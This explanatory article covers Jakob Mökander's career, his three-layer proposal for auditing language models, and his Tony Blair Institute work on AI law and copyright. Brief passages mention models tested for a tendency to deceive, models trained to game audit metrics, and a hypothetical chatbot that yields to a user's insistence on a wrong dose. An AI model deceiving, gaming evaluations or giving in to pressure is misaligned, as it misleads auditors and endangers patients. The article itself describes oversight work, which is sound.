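# Jakob Mökander: career, research on AI auditing and policy work

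## Who is Jakob Mökander, and how did an engineer come to lead a think tank's AI policy?

Jakob Mökander is a Swedish researcher who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, standards and internal controls intended to steer the technology. He trained as an engineer at Linköping University and wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Oxford on how to audit AI systems. By March 2025 he had become director of science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the think tank of the former British prime minister. He is also a research fellow at Yale University's Digital Ethics Center.

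Most of Mökander's academic publications are about auditing, and most have several authors. TBI later published the policy papers on AI law, copyright and national control over AI.

### What an AI audit is

AI auditing is similar to financial auditing. In a financial audit, an outside accountant compares a company's books with accounting rules that both sides knew beforehand, then signs an opinion on whether the books comply. Shareholders and lenders, who never see the books, rely on that opinion. AI auditing is a structured process that checks an organisation's or a system's past or present behaviour against predefined standards, rules or norms. These may be laws, technical standards or a company's own policies. In ethics-based auditing, the subject of Mökander's doctoral thesis, they are ethical principles such as fairness or respect for privacy.

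The definition covers organisations as well as software. An auditor might test whether a hospital's triage program treats patients of different backgrounds alike, and also ask whether anyone at the hospital is responsible for checking this.

In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) gave three reasons why the method is promising. Regular and transparent procedures contribute to good governance. Looking for risks while a system is still being designed can prevent harm. And an auditor who is independent of the organisation under review is more likely to be objective.

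Unlike AI audits, financial audits follow settled rules, and the law restricts who may sign them. When Mökander finished his thesis, private firms were already selling ethics audits, but nobody had settled what such an audit should contain. A company could announce that its system had passed one, but outsiders had little means of checking what that meant. Mökander warned that such audits might even do more harm than good by giving a false sense of security.

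An automated decision-making system is software that makes or supports decisions affecting people, such as a program that ranks job applicants or one that picks out tax returns for inspection. The thesis uses this term for the thing being audited, which emphasizes what the software does to people, whatever technique it uses.

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. This range of uses makes them hard to audit. An auditor can check whether a program that scores loan applications does that one job fairly, but the same language model may draft a contract for one customer and answer a medical question for another. Mökander began working on this problem near the end of the doctorate.

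### Linköping and New Delhi

Mökander holds an MSc in engineering, economics and management from Linköping University in Sweden, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he was a systems engineer by first training and that he tries to apply a "dual lens", looking at both how technologies work and how they affect society (*Financing and Scaling UK science and technology*, 2025).

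To explain why Britain produces fewer science and engineering graduates than Sweden, Germany or Switzerland, he also told the committee that the traditional route to a management job or a seat in Parliament has been law or classics in some English-speaking countries, and engineering or science in some other countries. If he is right, an engineer who moves into policy is less unusual in Sweden than in Britain.

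Mökander may have written an earlier student thesis, from 2014, on the Swedish electricity market. Rankless' *Jakob Mökander*, an automatically compiled publication list, includes the thesis from the database of KTH, the technical university in Stockholm. The thesis uses cost, volume and feasibility to sort the ways customers could shift their power use. The attribution is doubtful because the Oxford biography mentions no degree from KTH and such lists sometimes merge people who share a name.

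Mökander's next known post was in New Delhi, India, where he worked as a trade and investment adviser and helped set up international research and development projects in industry. Biographies differ on his employer. Oxford names the Swedish Trade & Invest Council, while *Jakob Mökander*, an undated biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, names the Swedish embassy. The council, known as Business Sweden, helps Swedish companies sell abroad and foreign companies invest in Sweden. Its *Sweden India Business Guide* gives the embassy as its New Delhi address, so the two accounts are easy to reconcile.

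The job had little to do with AI ethics. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Mökander recalls that he was happy in New Delhi, had no plans for a PhD, and applied to Oxford for personal reasons. He gave the Lords a shorter account, in which he moved to Britain from Sweden to do the doctorate. That account omits India and makes his career sound more deliberate.

### The Oxford Internet Institute

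Mökander took a second master's degree, in the social science of the internet, at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies how technology affects society. He stayed for a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD), which the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca funded. The company was also the subject of the thesis's case study. He submitted the thesis in Oxford's summer term of 2023 and says AstraZeneca supported him for three years, so he probably began the doctorate around 2020.

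When Mökander was in the second year, the Oxford Internet Institute described the aim of the research as helping organisations turn commitments to high-level ethical principles into verifiable criteria. This is recognisably an engineer's approach to ethics. When a company promises fair software, no one can yet test that promise, so the research problem is to specify a test and who should run it.

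Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who works on information and digital ethics, supervised the thesis and co-wrote much of the published work. Mökander credits him with shaping the thesis at every level, from the scope of the research to line-by-line comments on drafts. The substantive chapters grew out of journal articles, and Mökander names nine co-authors across them, including Jessica Morley, Mariarosaria Taddeo, David Watson and Margi Sheth. Sheth worked in AstraZeneca's research and development data office in Cambridge, and Mökander thanks her and three others in that office for industry insight and access to material over the three years. She later co-wrote a paper with him on how to classify AI systems.

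Many people contributed to this work, so it is often impossible to tell which ideas were Mökander's. He is the first author of most of the auditing papers, and his thesis, which joins several of them into one argument, is the best guide to how he saw the work as a whole.

### Two papers on AI and social theory

Ralph Schroeder, a sociologist at the Oxford Internet Institute, was Mökander's mentor rather than his supervisor. Mökander remembers walking around the University Parks with him discussing philosophy and sociology. The two also wrote papers together that are less about auditing than about what AI means for studying and running societies.

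*AI and Social Theory* sketched a programme in which AI models would test theories of society by how well those theories predict events. Its worked example was the sociologist Randall Collins's theory of the conditions under which states break down. According to the paper, AI could already help pull together evidence from many sources, but it still lacked capacities the full programme would need, including the ability to apply what it had learned in one setting to another.

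Their 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Rationalization, and the Limits of Control in the Public Sector*, starts from the work of Max Weber, the German sociologist who described modern administration as the gradual replacement of custom by calculation, with officials looking for the most efficient means to a given end. Mökander and Schroeder treated AI in the public sector as a continuation of that process. They tested this idea on a hypothetical case in which a government hands tax policy to an AI system and instructs it to reduce economic inequality.

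They concluded that such a system could be built to work but would have drawbacks. A machine that optimises for equality pushes out competing political values, overrides citizens' own sense of what they owe one another, and leaves people less room to govern themselves. Calculation also can't determine which ends to pursue, only how to pursue them. They saw one benefit for democracy, because a government must first write down what it wants a computer to optimise, and the public can then argue about it.

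The paper is in slight tension with Mökander's other work. He and Schroeder criticised rationalising assumptions, including too much faith that science can remove moral injustice, and argued that efforts to make AI legal, ethical and safe share them. Ethics-based auditing is one of those efforts. An auditor can check whether a system follows a set of principles, but someone else has to decide that the principles are the right ones.

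### From company software to language models

In the summer of 2022, Mökander was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that studies how governments and companies can manage advanced AI. Its summer fellowships give people early in their careers three months to work on one project and meet others in the field, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022). Mökander thanks several GovAI researchers for "intellectual sparring", including Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Jonas Schuett.

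Mökander and Schuett wrote a 2023 paper on auditing large language models with Floridi and Hannah Rose Kirk, an Oxford researcher on language models. It became the last substantive chapter of Mökander's thesis. His partnership with Schuett most likely began during the summer at GovAI, though none of the four has said when. The thesis's case study had examined AstraZeneca's efforts to govern its own software, while this chapter dealt with how to audit a general-purpose product that thousands of other companies would build on.

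Mökander spent the final year of his doctorate writing up his thesis at Princeton University, as a visiting scholar at the Center for Information Technology Policy, where computer scientists and social scientists study digital technology in public life. The timing suited his topic, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and language models became a public concern within weeks. He credited faculty including Mihir Kshirsagar, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan with creating "the ideal environment" for the writing. Narayanan now directs the centre and has become known for the view, set out on his homepage, *Arvind Narayanan*, that AI is a normal technology rather than an impending superintelligence.

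### McKinsey, Yale and the Tony Blair Institute

Mökander also worked as a management consultant in McKinsey & Company's risk and resilience practice, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which gives no dates. The practice advises organisations on how to withstand uncertainty in strategy and day-to-day operations, according to the company profile in Informa Connect's *Knowledge Partner*. The job probably came after the doctorate, because Oxford's biography from the second doctoral year mentions only earlier work in New Delhi, and there was time for a consulting post between the thesis and TBI. Mökander could also have spent a few years at McKinsey before India and left them out of the Oxford biography.

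The Yale affiliation continues the partnership with Floridi, the founding director of the university's Digital Ethics Center, which studies the ethics and governance of digital technology. Mökander holds the Yale position alongside the job in London. On Bluesky, Mökander (2025) listed it after the TBI post, with the title of international research fellow.

The Asian Development Bank's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* describes TBI as a not-for-profit organisation that advises political leaders on strategy, policy and implementation, with technology as a theme across all three. Mökander joined between the summer of 2023 and 25 March 2025, when he appeared before the Lords committee as TBI's director of science and technology policy.

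Mökander told the Science and Technology Committee that his team works in three areas: encouraging scientific innovation, getting breakthroughs to market faster, and governing new technologies responsibly. Auditing belongs to the third area, so his job is much broader than his earlier research, and it also extends beyond AI. He has advertised on Bluesky for a senior adviser to lead TBI's work on AI policy and governance, which suggests that he oversees that work as the head of a larger team rather than running all of it himself.

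Mökander's Oxford connection continued at the Tony Blair Institute (TBI). Keegan McBride, formerly of the Oxford Internet Institute, is a senior policy adviser at TBI on emerging technology, geopolitics and defence, according to DLD's *Keegan McBride*. TBI's *AI isolationism would be a mistake* lists McBride and Mökander as co-authors, with Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay and Alexander Iosad, of a paper on how much control over AI a country can hope to have.

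That paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, came out in January 2026 and is the most recent dated work connecting Mökander with TBI. The latest firm evidence that he was a director is from September 2025, when he used the title on Bluesky to announce a poll on public trust in AI. Computing, a trade publication, used the same title when it reported the results in *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*.

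## How did Mökander and colleagues propose to audit large language models?

By 2023, researchers had developed ways to audit AI programs used in recruitment, web search and medical diagnosis. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dealt with language models, which have no single use. One company trains the model, and many others then adapt it for purposes the developer may never learn about.

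An auditor therefore can't judge the model's risks from any one use. A mistake that hardly matters in a creative-writing tool could injure someone in a clinic. Responsibility for harm is also unclear, because the developer and the company that adapted the model can each blame the other.

Mökander and colleagues argued that auditing only finished products is not enough, because some risks begin much earlier, for instance when a developer chooses its training data. They agreed that other risks show up only in the finished products. They also held that developers should take precautions against foreseeable risks at the stages they control.

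They proposed three layers of audits: a governance audit of the company that builds the model, a model audit before release, and an application audit of products that use the model. To design the scheme, they reviewed 126 documents and conducted more than 20 interviews with researchers, professional auditors, AI developers and policymakers. They did not test it on a real model.

### Seven claims about workable audits

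The design rests on seven claims. In plain words:

1. Checking compliance with rules is not enough. Few standards for language models existed in 2023, so auditors also had to look for risks that no rule mentioned.
2. Outsiders have to do the auditing. Internal auditors see more, but managers can ignore them when their advice threatens the business.
3. Developers have to cooperate, because outsiders need their access and expertise.
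4. Auditors have to examine the company as well as the technology.
5. Methods for testing technology need large changes, because engineers designed them for systems with one function.
6. Auditors have to test the model itself, since its developer can't foresee every use and the companies adapting it need to know its weaknesses.
7. Some checking has to continue after release, because models can behave in ways that earlier tests did not reveal.

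Close cooperation with a developer can compromise an outside auditor's independence, because an auditor who relies on the developer for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Mökander and colleagues acknowledged this concern but said that it arises whoever does the auditing.

Mökander and colleagues presented the independent audit of the model itself as their main addition. Governance audits and application audits were already common in software engineering.

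### Governance audits

Governance auditors examine the developer's procedures before other companies adapt the model. They check whether the developer's quality and risk management can catch problems specific to language models. They document how the developer built the model, including its purpose, design choices, training data and tests. They also map who at the developer is responsible for what.

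To show why procedures matter, Mökander and colleagues cited a study of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs. The software made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The vendors quickly improved it after the study came out, which suggests that nobody had been checking for the problem and that it was not especially hard to fix.

Governance auditors need more access than anyone else in the scheme. Under confidentiality agreements, they need access to the developer's premises, internal documents, staff and training data. One reason is that the developer may have high-risk projects it prefers not to discuss in public. The full report goes to the developer's managers and directors and usually stays confidential, but regulators and companies that build on the model receive selected parts.

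### Model audits

Model auditors step in after the initial training and before anyone adapts the model. The authors recommended testing properties that bear on a known risk, carry over into later products, and lend themselves to measurement. They gave four examples:

- **Performance:** how well the model does on a range of tasks.
- **Robustness:** how it copes with unusual or hostile inputs.
- **Information security:** how hard it is to extract private training data from it.
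- **Truthfulness:** how often it produces falsehoods, and how bad the worst ones are.

Auditors would measure these with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. TruthfulQA, for instance, has 817 questions from 38 fields and yields a percentage score. Mökander and colleagues warned that a model could do well on it and still be unreliable in a specialised field.

The paper's example models, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, are now dated. It recommends BIG-bench partly because some of the benchmark's tasks seemed beyond the models of the time. An auditor today would need other tests, though the four properties are still worth testing.

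Model auditors would also look for gaps and biases in the training data. They would need to be able to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but they wouldn't need access to the developer's internal processes. Their report would describe what the model can and cannot do. The developer would use it to improve the model and write licence terms, and other companies would use it to design their products.

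### Application audits

An application audit has two parts. In the functionality audit, auditors ask whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical, and whether it fits the developer's intended uses and the model's known limits. In the impact audit, they study the product's effects on its users, other groups and the environment, regardless of its purpose.

The impact audit starts before launch, with trials in a controlled setting and analysis of what might go wrong. It continues after launch through regular reviews of the product's outputs, or through software that flags outputs that cross a set limit. Auditors usually need little more than the ability to use the product. Mökander and colleagues wanted governance and model audits to be compulsory for developers, application audits to be more selective, and at least a summary of each application audit to be made public.

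Mökander and colleagues used a 2021 list of risks by the DeepMind researcher Laura Weidinger and her coauthors. Governance audits are best suited to reducing malicious use, and model audits to detecting false information and leaks of private data. Discrimination depends heavily on context, so they left most of it to application audits.

### One chatbot through three layers

Suppose a hospital licenses a language model and builds a chatbot that answers patients' questions. The governance auditors visit the model's developer, not the hospital. They record that the developer allows general health information but forbids diagnosis, and they note where the medical text in the training data came from.

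The model auditors use that record to decide what to test. They find that the model gives worse answers in Polish than in English and sometimes accepts a wrong dose when a user insists on it. They include both weaknesses in their report.

The application auditors start from the developer's terms and the model report. If the chatbot diagnoses patients, it breaks the terms even if its diagnoses are accurate. If many of the hospital's patients speak Polish, the auditors ask what the hospital has done about the language problem. They also test whether the chatbot gives in when pressed about doses, first in a trial and then in real use.

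After launch, the logs show that the chatbot told some patients with chest pain to book a routine appointment. The hospital must fix the chatbot. The logs also go to the developer, which should use them to improve the model and correct its documentation. At the next governance audit, the auditors check whether the developer has a procedure for acting on such reports.

Existing institutions could do some of this auditing. The authors suggested, for example, that if a product counts as a medical device, its application audit could become part of the certification such devices already undergo.

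The example also shows a gap, because nobody conducts a governance audit of the hospital. The authors considered auditing the procedures of companies that build on models, but thought there were too many companies for this to be practical. Application auditors would check that the hospital has a plan for monitoring the chatbot, but they might not discover that the nurse responsible for reading the logs has no time to do it.

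### Who audits, and what happens after a failure

Mökander and colleagues acknowledged that auditing language models has limits. Concepts like truthfulness are hard to quantify, and developers may train models to score well on a metric once auditors rely on it. Some harms occur even when a model works well, such as translators losing work. Governance audits are also practical only while few companies can train large models.

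They deliberately left out who should do the auditing and how to make sure that someone acts on the results. On the choice of auditor, they listed five options:

- private firms that the developer chooses and pays
- a government agency
- an industry body that lives on members' fees
- non-profit organisations
- an international organisation

They wrote that private firms have a reason to keep up with the technology but also to please their clients. An agency would be more independent but might be slow, and other countries might not accept its verdicts. In their conclusion, they nevertheless urged developers to set up and fund an independent industry body.

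Mökander and colleagues maintained that the scheme's effectiveness does not depend on institutional design, but they also wrote that any auditing procedure is only as good as the institution delivering it. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the second is more convincing. Auditors can use the scheme to decide what to examine, whoever employs them, but it can't give the public much assurance until someone has the power to demand access and act on a bad result.

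In the hospital example, the governance auditors can recommend changes, but the developer decides whether to make them. The hospital can send its logs to the developer but can't force it to retrain the model. Mökander and colleagues wrote that an application with unacceptable effects must be redesigned or withdrawn, but didn't say who would order this. They suggested that developers make access to a model conditional on an application audit. The developer could then refuse access to a hospital that hadn't done the audit, but nobody would have similar power over the developer.

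### The version for generative AI

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024), which Mökander wrote with Justin Curl of Harvard Law School and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, later extended the scheme to systems that produce images, audio and code as well as text. Edward Elgar published the final version in 2025 as chapter 15 of the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*.

The chapter adapts the 2023 paper and keeps the three layers. It drops the seven numbered claims, though much of the reasoning behind them remains. It also omits truthfulness from the properties that model auditors should test, probably because it is hard to say what would make a picture truthful.

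Mökander and colleagues' most important addition was a warning that any fixed auditing procedure will become outdated as AI systems grow more autonomous, because it is hard to predict how a system will fail when it acts on its own in changing conditions. They repeated the five options for who should audit and again did not choose one.

### What outsiders audit now

Outside auditors have so far concentrated on models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outsiders were assessing the most capable systems as of December 2025. Assessors mostly tested what models can do and, increasingly, whether they tend to deceive. Most had the same access as an ordinary user, far less than the 2023 paper recommended for model auditors. Developers sometimes updated a model during a test, which made the earlier results useless.

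A few organisations get more access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, have run pilots with AI companies. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, the deepest access in such exercises covered some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards and one staff interview.

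The governance layer is much weaker. They knew of no established precedent for outsiders assessing a developer's risk culture or internal processes. Assessors also depend on the developer's goodwill for access, and sometimes for funding, so the questions the 2023 paper left open have mattered in practice.

Brundage and colleagues cite the three-layer scheme of governance, model and application audits among the work they build on. Their own proposal covers the whole company and adds four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far to trust an audit's conclusions. They think current practice reaches the lowest level at best and that the top two are not yet feasible. They also argue that an audit of a company using a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model, which supports the central idea of the three-layer scheme.

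In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) raise a more serious difficulty with model and application audits in general, without singling out this scheme. They found that outsiders do audit applications but usually treat the model inside as a black box. Modern products also contain search tools, safety filters and other companies' services, and harm can come from how these interact.

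They imagine an employee telling a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot responds accordingly, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Each part may have passed its own test, and an application auditor might notice the bad result but not be able to tell what caused it.

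This counts against the 2023 paper's claim that its three audits are together enough to identify the risks. The hospital's chatbot could go wrong in the same way, and no layer deals specifically with the parts between the model and the finished product. Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace data through the whole chain, but they offer research directions rather than a working method. They expect the problem to grow as AI agents choose their own tools while working.

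Governments have begun to decide who audits AI. In 2026, California passed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed a plan to require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

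Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that, according to the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the companies choose and pay the auditors themselves, the risk of collusion will be higher, according to the 2023 paper.

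## What has Mökander argued for at the Tony Blair Institute?

On 25 March 2025, Mökander told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that TBI sees "no tensions" between its aims of fostering science, speeding up the adoption of technology and governing it responsibly. He argued that people will adopt a powerful technology only if they trust it, and that good safeguards create that trust. He said safeguards also protect against large failures whose harm would outweigh the technology's benefits. He gave the example of nuclear energy, which a society can benefit from only if it has enough security.

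In the TBI poll Mökander announced that September, 38% of Britons saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity. The figures suggest TBI was right to worry about trust, but they can't show whether better safeguards would change people's minds.

Julia Willemyns, co-director of the policy campaign UK Day One, gave evidence beside him and described rules that do slow adoption. She said that British drone operators have to keep their drones in sight and that an 1835 highways law keeps robots off pavements. Mökander's claim is more plausible for safeguards against large failures than for rules like these.

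### Advice on British science

Most of Mökander's evidence was about why Britain does strong research but builds few large companies from it. He wanted to cap what universities take from the companies their researchers start. He also criticised the visas that give talented graduates two years in the country. These graduates then need an employer to sponsor them, which gives them a reason to choose a secure job over a start-up.

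He thought culture mattered too, and that some British academics feel uncomfortable about moving into business. Willemyns disagreed, saying that a friend of hers with a PhD in fusion engineering had joined a hedge fund for the money.

Mökander recommended long-term laboratories alongside universities, where scientists could work on hard problems without constantly applying for grants. He also wanted better access to public data. He said some leading Princeton researchers had gone to the Netherlands for their work on language models because it was the only place where they could use data on a whole population in a secure setting.

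He expected Britain to earn more from applying AI in finance, health care, energy and defence than from training large models. He also wanted Britain to bring other countries' standards closer together, and he praised AISI as a body that could coordinate standards for testing AI.

### A narrow law for frontier AI

Six months earlier, Mökander and five co-authors had set out how Britain should legislate on AI in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). The co-authors included Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute and Keegan McBride, who was still at Oxford.

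The Labour government was then drafting an AI bill that would reportedly make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into a public body at arm's length from ministers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies had promised to assess the risks of their frontier systems, decide what level of risk was intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and plan what to do if a model exceeded it.

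The paper supported a bill of this kind, but only as one part of a wider strategy. Britain leaves most AI oversight to the regulator of each sector, such as medicine or finance. The paper recommended keeping this system and giving the regulators more money, expertise and powers. The government had allocated £10 million to prepare existing regulators for AI, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. Some areas, such as educational technology, had no regulator.

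They wanted the frontier bill to be narrow, applying at first only to well-resourced developers of highly capable systems. They suggested calling it a "frontier-AI safety bill" so that nobody would mistake it for a general AI law.

They also wanted the law to be flexible, leaving most technical details to expert bodies. One such detail is which models the law should cover. The EU's AI Act used a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training, an American executive order used 10²⁶, and a Californian bill used a training cost of $100 million. Each measure is imperfect, since training costs may fall and someone could build a small model specifically to do harm. They expected lawmakers would need to combine several measures and update them over time.

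They wanted AISI to be legally independent but to have no regulatory powers. It would improve the testing of frontier systems, promote international standards, and support outside assessments of both the systems and their developers' safety practices. They feared that companies would cooperate less with a regulator. Yet they also wanted AISI to report publicly on whether companies were keeping their promises, and a company named for breaking them may stop trusting AISI even if it isn't a regulator.

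#### The audit layers return

The plan for outside assessments draws on Mökander's academic work. It calls for AISI to help develop methods for evaluating AI at the governance, model and application layers. It cites the 2023 paper on auditing language models and repeats that paper's idea that findings about a model and the products built on it should inform each other.

The 2023 paper had left open who should do the auditing. Under this later proposal, companies would be responsible for showing that their systems are safe and legal, probably by hiring assessors in a private market. AISI would develop the standards. The government could help the market grow by promising in advance to buy such services. Compulsory audits appear only in a list of options, alongside protection for whistleblowers and rewards for people who find safety flaws.

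Enforcement was still the weak point. The authors doubted that fines would change companies' behaviour much or that Britain alone could block a model's release worldwide. They wanted existing regulators to do most of the enforcing and thought a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be needed. In the meantime, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse.

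#### Who contributed

Four of the nine named contributors worked for AI companies: Jack Clark of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Microsoft, Rebecca Stimson of Meta and Max Fenkell of Scale AI. The other five came from universities and research organisations and included Mihir Kshirsagar, who had helped Mökander at Princeton.

According to one editor's note, co-authors need not agree with every point, and according to another, contributing does not mean endorsing. The recommendations therefore may not all be Mökander's own views. Companies that the bill might regulate contributed to the advice, as did some of the researchers who study them.

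### What happened to the bill

In September 2024, Mökander and his co-authors judged that frontier AI posed "limited" cyber, biological and national-security risks, and that these did not yet justify restrictive rules. They added that the government should prepare because nobody knew what future systems would be able to do.

That judgement is now out of date, at least for cyberattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency said that attackers were using existing methods in faster, cheaper and more persistent ways. The government had announced protective measures in October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

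The authors had suggested introducing the bill in early 2025, but Britain still has no dedicated AI law. The government wants international agreement on safeguards first and hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to get it (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

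The 2024 paper raised a similar worry, that most AI development happens abroad and that delaying a model only in Britain would do little for safety. It concluded that Britain should legislate carefully and align its rules with American and European ones, whereas Reynolds used the worry as a reason not to legislate alone.

In October 2026, the UK government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. That month, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

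### The case for a copyright exception

Mökander's most disputed work at TBI is *Rebooting Copyright*, an April 2025 report he wrote with four co-authors, including Amanda Brock, who heads the open-technology organisation OpenUK, and Mick Grierson, a computer scientist at the University of the Arts London.

Text and data mining means copying works so that a computer can analyse them. Since 2014, UK law has allowed this without a licence for non-commercial purposes. In December 2024, the government proposed extending the exception to commercial uses, including AI training, unless the rights holder opts out. The Tony Blair Institute supported the proposal, and Mökander called it "the best way to ensure we can remain at the forefront" in one of the institute's press releases.

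The report's main argument distinguishes between the material used to train a model and what the model produces. A chatbot that reproduces a novel breaches copyright, and the report argues that this should remain the case. It compares training to reading. Someone who reads the news and later sells advice based on it owes the newspaper nothing beyond the price of access. The comparison is imperfect because a reader does not store the newspaper's archive, and the report acknowledges that people can sometimes extract individual works from a trained model.

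Their practical argument is stronger. If Britain forbids training on public material, developers can train in Japan or Singapore and sell the finished model in Britain. To prevent this, Britain would have to keep out foreign models, which would deprive the rest of the economy of them and probably anger the United States. The current rules also hamper science. For example, the National Health Service often works with private suppliers, so it struggles to use an exception that covers only non-commercial research.

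#### How the opt-out would work

The paper acknowledges that opting out of AI training is difficult. Website owners can already post a file called robots.txt, which tells bots which pages to avoid. But the file identifies bots by name rather than by purpose, so an owner who wants a site to appear in search results but not in training data has to keep track of a growing list of bots.

The file also applies only to a web address, so it doesn't cover copies of a work posted elsewhere. If a singer blocks AI bots on her own website but a fan posts her song on a site that allows them, a developer could collect the song there without breaking that site's rules.

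Mökander and his co-authors proposed three remedies. A new international standard would let rights holders refuse particular uses of their work. Registries would let artists tag copies of their work across the internet, and each time developers trained a model, they would have to check whether the rights holder had opted out elsewhere, because an artist may opt out months after someone first listed the work. Developers would also have to be more open about what they collect, so that these rules could be enforced.

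#### A centre for AI and the arts

Mökander and his co-authors wanted the government to set up a Centre for AI and Creative Industries. It would bring artists and technologists together, develop tools and models for creative work, and provide training. They cited a 2024 survey in which 96% of artists said they had received no AI training.

They suggested paying for it with a small levy on broadband and mobile contracts. A rate of 0.1% would raise about £45 million a year. A rate of 0.44% would raise about £200 million and cost a household with one average contract of each kind about 31p a month. Organisations that collect royalties would distribute most of the remaining money to creators.

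The plan is less generous than it sounds. The report states that hundreds of millions of pounds would remain after funding the centre, which is impossible in a single year if the levy raises £200 million. TBI's press release described the money as coming "via the tech sector", although the report proposes a tax on consumers and states that it would have no direct impact on technology companies. The report rejects a tax on AI companies because such a tax might deter investors and provoke the United States.

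### The dispute over copyright

The film director Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, led much of the opposition to the government's plan. In an interview with Durbin, *Why Is the UK Giving Away Copyrighted Art to Silicon Valley?*, she called the terms deeply unfair because AI companies could take any work whose creator had not opted out. She said a usable opt-out was not yet technically possible and was at least 18 months away. According to Tech Monitor, she also criticised TBI's report, saying the government's ambition could not simply be for Britain to become "an AI hub for Silicon Valley".

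Other critics included the novelist Jonathan Coe and the composer Ed Newton-Rex, a former executive at Stability AI, according to The Digital Insider's *Tony Blair Institute AI copyright report sparks backlash*.

The music industry trade publication Music Business Worldwide raised similar objections in *Tony Blair’s institute just published an AI report*. It argued that an opt-out reverses how copyright normally works, because creators have to act to prevent a use that would otherwise require permission. It also doubted that the levy would reflect the value of the music, given that recorded music earned $29.6 billion worldwide in 2024.

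Cambridge researchers had criticised the government's proposal before TBI published its report. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Government’s proposed ‘opt-out’ model for training AI* (2025) reports that they found no proof that changing copyright law would increase investment, which weakens the economic case for the exception. TBI itself acknowledged that expensive energy and shortages of talent and computing power also discourage companies from training AI in Britain.

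Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues (2025) set out the most developed alternative in *Copyright and AI in the UK opting-in or opting-out?* They argued that opt-outs are hard to implement, raise costs and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. They proposed giving developers more freedom to use works for research but requiring permission before a product goes on sale. Developers would have to disclose which works they used, and artists would get a share of the licence fees that publishers and producers negotiate.

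TBI thanked Martin Kretschmer, among other experts, for feedback on its report, so the authors had probably heard some of these objections. Both sides claim to protect small AI companies. TBI argued that only rich companies could afford licences for everything they train on, while Kretschmer and his co-authors thought the cost of handling opt-outs would keep newcomers out. Free research before launch would help a start-up build its product, but the start-up would still need licences to sell it.

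Mökander said in The Innovator's *Rebooting Copyright For The Age Of AI* that creators need more funding but that copyright law "may not be the best way" to provide it. He also said that harmonised international standards should be a top priority, because AI development would otherwise move to the countries with the weakest rules.

#### Larry Ellison's money

The dispute also drew attention to who pays for TBI. Tech Monitor reported that Larry Ellison, the American billionaire and co-founder of the software company Oracle, had committed $270 million to the institute. Oracle sells computing power to AI developers, so Ellison stands to gain from policies that encourage AI training. TBI replied that it maintains "intellectual independence" over its policy work.

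The funding is a good reason to read the report carefully, but it doesn't show that Ellison influenced it. The objections to the opt-out don't depend on who funded the report.

#### The government's obligation

Kidron's campaign did change the law. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, it secured a requirement in the Data (Use and Access) Act that the government assess the economic impact of its copyright proposals and report on each option. The institute also noted that many creators were early users of AI and mainly wanted companies to ask permission and pay.

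### Control, steer or depend

In March 2025, Lord Drayson, a member of the Lords Science and Technology Committee, pointed out to Mökander that Britain had no large AI model of its own. Mökander answered that "sovereign AI" can mean very different things. A British company might develop a model but run it on American-owned computers, and even if those computers were in Britain, the US government might be able to demand access to some of the data. He said the goal ranges from very feasible to impossible, depending on how much control a country wants.

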